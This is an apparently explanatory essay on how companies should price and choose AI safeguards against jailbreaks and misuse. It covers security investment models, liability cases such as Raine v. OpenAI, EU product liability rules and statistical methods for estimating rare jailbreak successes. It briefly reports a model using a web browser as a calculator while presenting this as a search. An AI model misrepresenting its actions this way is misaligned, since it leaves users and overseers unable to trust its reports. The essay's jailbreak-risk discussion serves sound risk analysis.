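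Anthropic says a legitimate security test differs from a crime in who does it and with what permission, and it expects to block high-risk work until it can limit access to people it knows are acting properly. It lists log analysis and responding to a break-in as benign, so by its own standard, blocking work like Hugging Face's would be an error. OpenAI promises "safeguards that rise with capability" and special access for defenders, and has a version of GPT-5.4 for security work.

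The complaint about blocked requests is strongest where an open model can do the same job, because blocking the request slows defenders without keeping anything from attackers. It is weaker for abilities that only the best guarded models have, since refusals do keep those from attackers. Special access resolves much of the remaining complaint, but only for defenders who arrange it in advance. A hospital that discovers a network break-in on a Saturday night can't wait for someone to check its credentials.

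### What remains for low-stakes products

In early 2025, a supermarket could reasonably have declined to increase its recipe assistant's running costs by almost a quarter to stop the occasional rude answer. Now that the increase is 1%, computing costs are no longer much of a reason to decline. Stronger safeguards are now worth the cost for more products, and will be for still more if developers include cheap checks in the models they rent out.

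Some costs stay the same even when a classifier needs less computing. Writing rules and testing a classifier costs about as much for a thousand customers as for a million, so a small company will usually do better with its supplier's safeguards than with its own. The published savings also come from classifiers that screen for weapons content, so a filter for bad language or for conversations with children would need its own tests.

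Even a free filter will refuse some harmless requests. People ask a recipe assistant about sharp knives, raw meat, alcohol and the kindest way to kill a lobster. Filters for models with dangerous abilities use a wide margin, which means they also block harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A supermarket that copied this margin would refuse many ordinary cooking questions to prevent a few embarrassing screenshots. It should keep the margin narrow and test the filter on a few thousand real cooking questions before launch.

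## How much protection is worth paying for

Once a supermarket has tested its filter on real cooking questions, it still has to decide whether to pay for a better one. The standard approach in the economics of computer security is to keep spending on protection until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, as *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) describes. Any further protection would cost the company more than it saves.

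*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a less mathematical account of the same model, uses the example of an invented manufacturer of household appliances. A break-in to one of the company's databases would cost it $100 million and has a 20% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $20 million.

| Spending on protection | Expected loss that remains | Saved by the latest million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 million | – |
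| $1 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $2 million | $6.7 million | $3.3 million |
| $3 million | $5 million | $1.7 million |
| $4 million | $4 million | $1 million |

The fourth million dollars spent on protection only just pays for itself. A fifth would save only about $670,000, so the company stops at four. In this model, it is right to accept the remaining 4% chance of losing $100 million.

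### The formula

Gordon and Loeb write v for the chance that an attack succeeds with the present safeguards. L is the loss from a success, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all, so the expected loss is vL. If the company spends a further z dollars, the chance of success falls to

v / (αz + 1)

where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. Spending 1/α dollars halves the risk, and spending the same amount again reduces it only to a third.

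The company wants to minimise its spending plus the loss that remains:

z + vL / (αz + 1)

One more dollar of spending reduces the second term by αvL / (αz + 1)². Setting that equal to one dollar and solving for z gives the best amount to spend:

z* = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

Gordon and Loeb give an example with α = 0.00001, so spending $100,000 halves the risk. If the expected loss is $200,000 a year, then αvL is 2 and the company should spend $41,421, or about 21% of the expected loss. This cuts the expected loss to $141,421, so the company is $17,157 better off than if it had spent nothing.

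For a company that sells a chatbot, the expected loss includes refunds it shouldn't have paid, staff time spent on complaints and customers who leave. The cost of protection should include false refusals. A filter that costs $30,000 to run and wrongly refuses 40,000 requests, at a dollar of lost goodwill each, costs $70,000 in total.

With this formula, the best amount to spend is at most a quarter of the expected loss, and it reaches that maximum only when αvL is 4. Gordon and Loeb also consider functions in which protection works faster, dividing v by (αz + 1)^β, where β is at least 1. As β grows, the maximum rises from 25% towards 1/e, or about 37%. They found the same 37% maximum for a second class of functions, v^(αz+1), in which each additional $10,000, for example, removes the same share of the remaining risk.

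The ceiling became a popular rule of thumb. In September 2026, the Robert H. Smith School of Business reported in *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* that Gordon, Loeb and a colleague still recommend it for attacks that use AI. By this rule, a company with an expected loss of $200,000 should be suspicious of any proposal to spend more than about $74,000 to prevent it.

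### When the best amount is zero

If the expected loss in the example is below $100,000, the formula gives a negative number and the company should spend nothing. At an expected loss of $60,000, even the first dollar spent on protection saves only 60 cents. In general, protection isn't worth buying unless the expected loss exceeds 1/α, the amount of spending that would halve the risk.

If the supermarket expects rude screenshots of its recipe assistant to cost it $20,000 a year, it should buy no further protection at this price. This result applies only to additional spending, because the calculation starts from the safeguards the company already has. It doesn't justify switching off the refusal training and classifiers that come with the AI model, since the supermarket still benefits from them.

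Whether to spend nothing also depends on the price of protection. If halving the risk cost $10,000 instead of $100,000, an expected loss of $20,000 would justify spending about $4,100.

Fixed costs have the opposite effect. Gordon and Loeb assume that even the first dollar buys some protection, but a company has to write the rules for a new filter and test it before it blocks anything. In the $200,000 example, a fixed cost of more than $17,157 would wipe out the benefit, and the best amount to spend would drop from $41,421 to zero.

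With the second class of functions, the best amount to spend can also be zero for very weak products. With a potential loss of $400,000 and the same α, protection is worth buying only if attacks succeed between roughly 10% and 70% of the time. Below that range the company is already safe enough, and above it spending a little makes hardly any difference. Gordon and Loeb compare being above the range to planning to sell part of a business when so many people know about the plan that keeping it secret would cost too much.

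A supermarket may not be able to stop its chatbot from ever saying anything silly, because almost anyone who tries will find a way to make it do so. The supermarket would do better to limit what a successful attempt can do, for example by letting the chatbot pick only from the supermarket's own recipes, or to accept the silliness.

### When a company should spend more than 37%

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% ceiling holds for every reasonable function. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) showed that it does not. Mathematicians later extended the ceiling to a much larger group of functions, in which each extra dollar removes at most the same share of the remaining risk as the dollar before.

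Willemson considered threats that a company can eliminate by spending enough, say b dollars. If it spends z dollars, the chance of a successful attack is v(1 − z/b)^k, where v is the chance with no spending. Near b, each dollar removes a large share of the small remaining risk, so further spending is worthwhile. Under Gordon and Loeb's original conditions, the best amount to spend can come arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss. One of those conditions is that the chance of a successful attack changes smoothly with spending (its second derivative must be continuous). Willemson saw no practical reason for this requirement, and without it the best amount can approach 100%.

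Suppose a company's expected loss falls in a nearly straight line as it spends more on protection. Each dollar saves about $1.05, and $190,000 would remove an expected loss of $200,000 completely. Every dollar up to the last is then worth spending, so the company should spend 95% of its expected loss.

Few jailbreak safeguards eliminate a risk completely, because testers keep finding ways past them, but removing a feature can. An image generator that can't edit uploaded photographs can't undress the people in them, whatever the prompt. If the feature brings in $190,000 a year and its misuse costs $200,000, the company should remove it, even though the revenue it gives up is far more than 37% of the loss from misuse. The 37% ceiling is therefore a reasonable check on a budget for filters and staff, but not on a decision to remove a feature.

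Willemson also pointed out that nobody had shown that either class of functions describes a real defence. Results from real safeguards do fit the idea of diminishing returns. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, for instance, one classifier produced nearly all the reduction in risk, and six more layers added almost nothing. But the risk fell in one large drop, not along a smooth curve. A company choosing between whole safeguards doesn't need the formula. It can judge each one by whether it saves more than it costs, given the safeguards already in place.

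### Attackers who respond

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the company's spending can change how often attacks succeed but not how attackers behave. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) models an attacker who responds to the company's spending. The company spends first, then the attacker sees how good the defence is and decides how many attempts to make, given the cost of each attempt and the prize for succeeding.

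In one example, the company stands to lose $100,000, the attacker stands to gain $70,000, and each attempt costs the attacker $3,500. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the attacker does best by making about four attempts and succeeds 93% of the time. If the company halves the chance to 25%, the attacker makes about six attempts and still succeeds 83% of the time. In the original model, the same improvement would have halved the company's losses, but here the extra attempts cancel most of the benefit.

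The attacker gives up when an attempt succeeds less than about one time in twenty, because the prize no longer covers the cost of trying. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to get there the "price of deterrence". In this example, where attempts start with a 50% chance of success, it is about $73,000, and spending that much is the company's best choice. With the same figures, the original formula gives an optimal budget of about $12,500.

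Ebel and Mitra find that the company's best choice is always to pay the full price of deterrence, to spend nothing, or, for some kinds of defence, to spend an amount in between. The best amount can jump when the starting level of protection changes slightly, and it can be close to the whole potential loss.

The cost of an attempt matters a great deal for AI products because sending another prompt costs almost nothing. If an attempt cost $35 instead of $3,500, the attacker in the example would keep trying until the success rate fell to about one in 2,000. A company facing people who jailbreak for profit may therefore gain more by banning accounts and checking identities, which make attempts more expensive, than by making each attempt a little less likely to work.

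Casual misusers are easier to deter because they gain so little from a successful jailbreak that even a weak filter can make it not worth the effort.

The model assumes an attacker who knows the odds, cares only about money and learns nothing from failed attempts. But a skilled jailbreaker does learn from them, and someone who wants to hurt a particular person may keep trying even when they expect to lose money. Both kinds of attacker would make deterrence more expensive than Ebel and Mitra's figures suggest.

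### One jailbreak, many losses

Gordon and Loeb assume a single threat that causes a fixed loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* says the same analysis covers several breaches in a year, provided one can ignore any dependence between them. That dependence usually matters for jailbreaks, because a method that works for one person tends to work for everyone until the company blocks it.

Two hypothetical shops have chatbots that can issue $50 refunds. The first loses $200,000 a year to 4,000 customers who each find their own trick. The second loses nothing in most years, but each year there is a one-in-ten chance that someone posts a method online and 40,000 people use it, at a cost of $2 million. Both have an expected annual loss of $200,000, so under the formula both should spend $41,421.

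But the two shops should spend the money differently. The first needs a better filter, because blocking one customer's trick does little to stop the others. The second could avoid most of its loss by noticing the method on the first day and switching off refunds for an afternoon. It might also want to spend more than the formula gives, because it may not survive a $2 million loss. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses for much the same reason.

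If a hundred shops rent the same model, one jailbreak may work on all of them at once, and none of the shops can fix it alone. The developer can protect them all with one repair, so a dollar it spends on safeguards may prevent far more loss than a dollar spent by any single shop. But the developer will take the shops' losses into account only if it bears some of them.

### Whose loss counts

So far the expected loss has included only the company's own losses. Suppose the product with the $200,000 expected loss is also expected to cause $5 million of harm a year to people outside the company, such as pensioners who lose savings to scams written with its help. The expected loss to society as a whole is then $5.2 million. With that figure in the formula, αvL is 52 and the best amount to spend is about $621,000.

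| Spending on safeguards | Company's remaining loss | Outsiders' remaining harm | Total, with spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200,000 | $5 million | $5.2 million |
| $41,000 (best for the company) | $141,000 | $3.54 million | $3.72 million |
| $621,000 (best for everyone together) | $28,000 | $693,000 | $1.34 million |

Moving from the second row to the third costs the company an extra $580,000 a year and saves it only $114,000. Outsiders would gain $2.84 million, but they don't pay for the safeguards. A company that bears only its own loss will stay in the second row, even if its estimates are accurate.

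*Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) extends the original model to include harm to outsiders, and shows that this raises the best amount to spend by at most 37% of that harm. In the example, the limit would be $1.85 million, and the actual increase is well below it.

Counting harm to outsiders can also raise the right amount to spend from zero to a substantial sum. The maker of a small image app might expect to lose $50,000 a year from misuse, mostly in complaints. By the formula, it should spend nothing. If the app also causes $350,000 of harm to strangers whose photographs people misuse, the right amount is $100,000. Humiliation is hard to price, but leaving it out amounts to pricing it at zero. The supermarket's recipe assistant harms hardly anyone outside the company, so the right amount for it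 is still zero.

Sometimes a safeguard benefits the company more than society. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the model to include attacks diverted to other targets. If a better filter only sends a swindler to a competitor's chatbot, the company avoids a loss but the pensioners are no safer. A regulator should therefore give a company less credit for diverting misuse than for preventing it, though it may be hard to tell which has happened.

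### Judge Hand's test

Negligence law uses a similar calculation. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand considered a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away, the size of the resulting loss, and the burden of adequate precautions. If the burden is less than the probability times the loss, a company that skips the precaution is negligent. Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

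In the table above, the precautions added from the second row to the third cost $580,000 and prevent $2.84 million of harm to outsiders. Under Hand's test, the company owes them that protection. If it spends only $41,000, it may have to pay for the harm, which is far more expensive than the added precautions. If a court applied the test perfectly, spending $621,000 would therefore be best for the company too.

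Hand's test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, so a company's duty to use safeguards grows as they get cheaper. As the cost of classifiers falls, a company will find it harder to argue that using them in an ordinary chatbot is too great a burden.

Courts rarely have the numbers, though, and juries usually decide without a formula what a reasonable person would have done. Many victims also never sue. They may not know that an AI product played a part, may be unable to prove it, or may have lost too little to justify paying a lawyer. If outsiders recover only a tenth of their losses, the company faces an expected loss of $700,000 instead of $5.2 million, and it does best by spending about $165,000 on protection. That is four times what it would spend with no liability, but little more than a quarter of what it should spend. Liability also fails when a company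 is too small to pay the damages.

Public authorities can sue on behalf of people who don't. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on the same day in October 2026.

### Is a chatbot a product?

American law is often stricter about defective products than about services. For some defects, a manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless. A chatbot company's liability can therefore depend on whether its chatbot counts as a product, which courts are still deciding.

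National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve cases against OpenAI that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". In a 2025 case against Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product because the complaint was about specific design features. That ruling only let the case continue, and other courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products.

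A plaintiff who alleges a design defect often has to show that a safer design was feasible. The *National Law Review* suggests this may be difficult with language models, because developers can't trace a given answer to a particular piece of programming. But a classifier can stop a harmful answer without any change to the model, even if no one knows why the model wrote it. If a competitor runs such a classifier at low cost, the plaintiff has a good example of what the company could have done.

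### "The user broke the rules"

A company whose safeguards fail can argue that it had forbidden users to get around them. OpenAI made this argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued in August, alleging that the chatbot had coached him.

In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said Raine had shown serious risk factors for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Carrier Management (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters. PC Gamer quotes the filing's claim that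 the harm came from "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI also relied on a clause in its terms that limits its liability, according to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI's argument has some merit in principle. A user who spends weeks defeating good safeguards bears much of the responsibility for the result, and a company that had to pay for every such case might withdraw useful products. The argument gets weaker as the safeguards get easier to bypass. A company that employs people to find jailbreaks can hardly call jailbreaking unforeseeable, and OpenAI had itself acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The 100 referrals show that a safeguard was working,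 but they also count against the company because the system had detected danger more than 100 times and the conversations continued.

Under the Hand test, a rule in the terms of use is a very cheap precaution that prevents very little. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that AI developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms but had never gone to court over it. They doubt that many of the terms would be enforceable. Their article is about companies enforcing the rules against users, not defending themselves against users' families, but it suggests that the rules do little to prevent misuse. They do even less in a talking toy, since a four-year-old can't agree to terms.

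Henderson and Lemley also note that terms bind only the people who deal with the company. This matters most for harm to outsiders, who never agreed to them. Courthouse News reports that the estate of Suzanne Adams is suing OpenAI over her son's actions, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions. A woman is also suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues in that case that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

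So when the victim is an outsider, the dispute is over what the company could foresee. The maker of Grok could have foreseen harm much more easily, because Grok produced sexual images of real people when users simply asked. Women in those images have brought a proposed class action, and in September 2026 a federal judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The judge has not yet decided whether the company is liable.

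### Europe's new rules for software

The EU has settled some of these questions in its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes either the defect or the causal link too hard to prove, a court can presume it.

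Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its foreseeable uses and intended users. A talking teddy bear will therefore have to meet a higher standard than a tool for programmers. The Directive doesn't specify how many hours of attack a safeguard must withstand, so judges will have to decide when a jailbreak is easy enough to make the product defective.

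The terms-of-use defence is weaker under these rules because a company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. A court may reduce the compensation if the victim was partly at fault, so a company could still argue as OpenAI did in the Raine case. But if a third party jailbreaks a defective product and hurts someone else, the company still owes the victim the full amount.

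Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so a hospital can't use it to recover the cost of a cyberattack. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Psychological harm counts if doctors recognise it as a medical condition, but a violation of privacy doesn't count by itself. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online may therefore have no claim under the Directive unless the discovery makes her ill. The EU's separate ban on systems that make such images partly fills this gap through fines, but she doesn't receive the money.

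### Insurance and reputation

Insurance can turn a possible lawsuit into a yearly premium, which a company may find harder to ignore. But it improves safeguards only if the premium depends on them. In the $5.2 million example, the company would spend the full $621,000 if its insurer cut the premium by a dollar for every dollar of expected harm prevented. It would have little reason to spend anything if the insurer charged every company the same.

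To set premiums for jailbreak risk, insurers need to know how often jailbreaks lead to claims, but they have little claims history to go on. Published tests of jailbreak resistance could help, though they measure how hard a model is to jailbreak rather than how much harm results. Insurers also prefer losses that happen independently, like house fires in different towns. If many of their customers use the same model, one jailbreak could bring claims from all of them in the same week. Liability insurance also covers only what a company legally owes, so it doesn't compensate people for harms for which the company isn't legally liable.

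Bad publicity can get a product fixed faster than a lawsuit can. FoloToy repaired its teddy bear within about a month of PIRG's report. But buyers react to what they can see. A screenshot of a swearing chatbot shows which product is at fault and spreads in an afternoon, while a pensioner who receives a well-written scam letter usually has no idea which chatbot wrote it, if any did. A company that chooses safeguards to protect its reputation will therefore spend too much on preventing swearing and too little on preventing fraud. Customers also notice false refusals immediately and may leave for a competitor with weaker safeguards.

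## When harms are rare but severe

A company will hear from its customers about swearing and false refusals every week, but it may hear nothing about a disaster until one happens. Suppose its product causes $200,000 of routine losses a year and has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster that does $10 billion of damage. The risk of disaster then adds $1 million a year to the expected loss, five times as much as the routine losses.

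The company's own records won't show this. Even over 50 years there is a 99.5% chance that no disaster happens, so an estimate based on past losses will come out at about $200,000 a year. A filter that stops nine tenths of the routine misuse would noticeably reduce losses, saving $180,000 a year. A safeguard that cuts the chance of the disaster by a fifth would have no noticeable effect in most years, but it would save more on average, $200,000 a year.

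The usual rule of spending until another dollar saves only a dollar would work here if the company knew the probability of the disaster. At one in 1,000, the disaster adds $10 million a year to the expected loss. At one in 100,000, it adds $100,000, which is half the routine loss. Nobody can look up this probability, and a tenfold error in it can decide whether the company should worry mainly about the disaster or about the screenshots.

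Estimates for real disasters have the same problem. The median expert estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is that AI could add 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, such an epidemic would cost at least $1 trillion, so the added risk has an expected cost of at least $9.5 billion a year across all AI companies.

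### What testing cannot rule out

Testing may not establish how likely a jailbreak is to succeed. If testers make 3,000 attempts to jailbreak a product and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million attempts by the public would produce 10,000 successes.

This limit comes from the rule of three, which FAR.AI also used to estimate a minimum price for jailbreaking the best-defended models. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. After n failures, testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 3/n, but they can't conclude that it is zero.

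Drug researchers use the same rule when a suspected side effect hasn't appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns reviewers not to assume a treatment is harmless because no events were recorded, and tells them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Jailbreak tests need the same check, because graders can miss successful attacks. With a grader like FAR.AI's, which missed about 24% of real jailbreaks, 3,000 attempts graded as failures would only show that the rate is below about 0.13%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 3,000 attempts concerned biology, the limit for biology is 1%.

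Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million attempts would take about 3 million attempts without one. Yet a failure that rare will turn up in a popular product. A failure with a one-in-a-million rate has a 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63%, chance of happening at least once in a million attempts, and people send language models billions of requests a day.

The rule of three also assumes that the public's attempts resemble the testers'. Attackers look for whatever the testers left out, so their success rate could be well above the limit.

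### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Since 2025, researchers have developed ways to estimate rare failures before they happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a model's answers to the same request vary, so a request it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests most likely to get a harmful answer, and a larger collection of requests tends to contain riskier ones.

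They found that this growth in risk follows a regular pattern. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the riskiest of 100 requests gets a harmful answer once in 10^6 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does once in 10^4 tries. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will get a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

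The researchers tested this on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Their method underestimated the risk from the riskiest request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The lower rate is useful because an underestimate could persuade a company to release a dangerous product. But in the example above, a tenfold error was enough to decide whether the disaster mattered. The simulated attackers also didn't adapt to the model's refusals, as real ones would.

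*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing each harmful request once can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer. The researchers sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests when they sent each one once, but it answered 74% at least once when they sent each one 10,000 times.

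Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, but there is a shortcut. It involves altering a copy of the model to make harmful answers common, then weighting each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the altered copy gives harmful answers half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's rate is about one in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of that size from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, which a company that rents its model from another company doesn't have.

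The same study gives a reason to distrust any estimate for a single request. An ordinary paraphrase of one insulting question, with no jailbreak, raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, another of the models, from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

Other methods forecast what happens when an attacker keeps trying. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the formula

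1 − S(N) = (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

where S(n) is the share of harmful requests answered within n tries, N is a larger number of tries, and α measures how quickly the remaining refusals give way. If half the requests are answered within 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 80% will be answered within 1,000. Using 100 tries per request, the researchers predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. This is accurate, but it only looks ahead by a factor of ten.

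OpenAI has used real traffic to forecast how often a new model will give bad replies. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the bad ones. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It concerned how often the model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

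Williams and colleagues designed their study to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 0.003% of conversations. A failure just under that threshold could still happen about 30,000 times in a billion conversations. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10%.

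A company may also want to know how likely it is to meet a kind of failure it has never seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for deciding when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. Testers keep running the system and note each new kind of failure. As these become rarer, the rule lowers its upper limit on the chance that the next session contains one. On records of AI coding agents, it took an average of 3,045 correctly labelled sessions to show, with 95% confidence, that this chance was below 10%. With an automated grader, people had to label only 896 sessions, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943.

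A limit of 10% may be enough for a coding assistant whose mistakes a programmer can undo. The rule of three implies that a one-in-a-million limit requires at least 3 million sessions, even if no new kind of failure appears in them.

### When everything fails at once

Companies often use several safeguards to make a rare failure even rarer. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, by the US policy group ARI, gives the example of five safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 0.001% of attacks get through.

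If one attack in a hundred exploits a weakness that all five layers share, slightly more than 1% of attacks get through, about a thousand times as many as when the layers fail independently. Shared weaknesses are likely when a company trains its layers on similar examples.

Test results can be related in the same way. If 3,000 attempts are variations on 30 ideas, and an attempt's success depends on the idea behind it, the testers have learned little more than they would from 30 attempts. The rule of three then gives a limit of 10% rather than 0.1%.

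Many people can use the same universal jailbreak, so a large user base doesn't even out the losses as it would if each person had to find a separate one. Harms that arrive together can also be worse than the same harms spread out. Ten hospitals hit by cyberattacks over ten years can each send patients to neighbouring hospitals, but if all ten are in one region and are hit in the same week, their neighbours may be unable to take them. A company that multiplies the number of successful attacks by the average damage from an isolated attack will underestimate the harm when attacks cluster like this.

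### Losses without a reliable average

An expected loss is an average, and some kinds of loss have no stable average. The table covers two invented types of accident that always do at least $1 million of damage and sometimes do far more. It shows how much accidents of each size add to the average loss. Accidents ten times as large are ten times as rare in the first type and a hundred times as rare in the second.

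| Size of accident | Added to the average if ten times as rare | Added if a hundred times as rare |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | $2.3 million | $1.8 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | $2.3 million | $180,000 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $2.3 million | $18,000 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $2.3 million | $1,800 |
| All sizes | No limit | $2 million |

Both cases have fat tails, which means that extreme losses are far more likely than they would be under a bell curve, but the first case has no finite average. If a company stopped counting losses at $100 million, its estimate of the average would be almost exactly right in the second case, while in the first it would depend entirely on where the company stopped counting.

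*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that possible catastrophes can undermine cost-benefit analysis. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so analysts must infer it from limited evidence. Allowing for that uncertainty turns a bell curve into a distribution with a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes are more likely. More evidence makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as the bell curve's.

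Each further loss hurts more than the last, because a society that has lost almost everything badly needs what remains. In Weitzman's model, this effect grows faster than the probability of such losses shrinks, so there is no limit to how much society should give up today to protect a little of its future consumption. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

An analyst can remove the infinity by capping the worst loss. Weitzman did so with a figure modelled on the value of a human life but meant to represent the value of civilisation. The answer then depends on the cap, and nobody knows which figure is right. In Weitzman's example, raising the figure from 100 to 1,000 times a person's yearly consumption makes an extra unit of consumption in the worst case about a hundred times as valuable. Weitzman thought the only legitimate solution was strong prior knowledge that limits the total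 damage.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions beyond fat tails. In a simplified version, it holds only if a measure of people's risk aversion is greater than one plus a measure of how quickly the tail shrinks. Nordhaus estimated the tail measure from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. If that measure is about 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, higher than economists normally observe. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case of the theorem, but that analysts should keep watching for one.

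Nordhaus seems right that the infinite result is fragile. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form. But the reassuring data come from wars, revolutions and commodity shocks, and they are of little use for judging the risk of an engineered pandemic, for which no such record exists.

Nordhaus also describes a check that a company can use without settling the theory. Builders might plan for an earthquake that comes once in 100 years, then repeat the calculation for ones that come once in 1,000 and 10,000 years. They can ignore the rarer earthquakes if the safe distance from the fault barely changes, but if it keeps growing, the rarest earthquakes determine where to build. A supermarket that does this for its recipe assistant will soon find that worse scenarios don't change the safeguards it needs. A developer whose model can help with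 pathogens may find that every larger epidemic justifies stronger safeguards.

### More than a company can pay

Liability law can give a company a reason to prevent harm to outsiders, but only up to the value of its assets. Suppose a start-up worth $50 million has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, and a safeguard costing $100,000 a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year. But because the start-up can lose only $50 million, the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only $2,500 a year.

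The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, because a court can't collect a judgment from someone who has too little money. If a company is liable for all the harm it causes, this safeguard pays for itself only if the company is worth at least $2 billion. If the company is liable only when careless, the threshold falls to $1 billion, because buying the safeguard then removes its whole liability instead of half. Liability can therefore give a company worth much less than $10 billion a financial reason to guard against a $10 billion disaster, but the company still needs substantial assets.

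Larger disasters justify more expensive safeguards, so a company must be worth more before self-interest leads it to pay for them. If an epidemic would cost $1 trillion and has the same probability, spending $10 million a year to halve that probability is worthwhile. A company liable for all the harm would have to be worth $200 billion to spend that much out of self-interest.

The law could require companies to carry insurance, since those with few assets to lose have little reason to buy it otherwise. That would work for a $1 billion loss, but a large enough loss could bankrupt the insurer too. For the largest disasters, lawmakers would have to require safeguards directly, because the threat of making companies pay afterwards would not be credible.

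### Harm that nobody can undo

Much of the software industry releases a product and fixes problems as they appear. This works when the first failure does little harm or someone can repair the damage, but not for a pathogen that has begun to spread.

When harm is permanent, it makes sense to start with strict safeguards and loosen them later. Suppose a new model without strict safeguards has a 1% chance of helping to cause $1 billion of damage in its first year, and a year's study will show whether the danger is real. Strict safeguards for that year would cost $3 million, mostly in lost customers. Without them, the expected harm is $10 million, so the company should start with them. If someone could cheaply repair nine tenths of the damage, the expected harm would be only about $1 million, and the company could start with looser safeguards.

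Anthropic started with strict biology safeguards on Fable 5, which slowed biologists down somewhat. If the company had started with loose safeguards and found they were too loose, it might not have been able to correct the mistake.

### The case against planning for the worst

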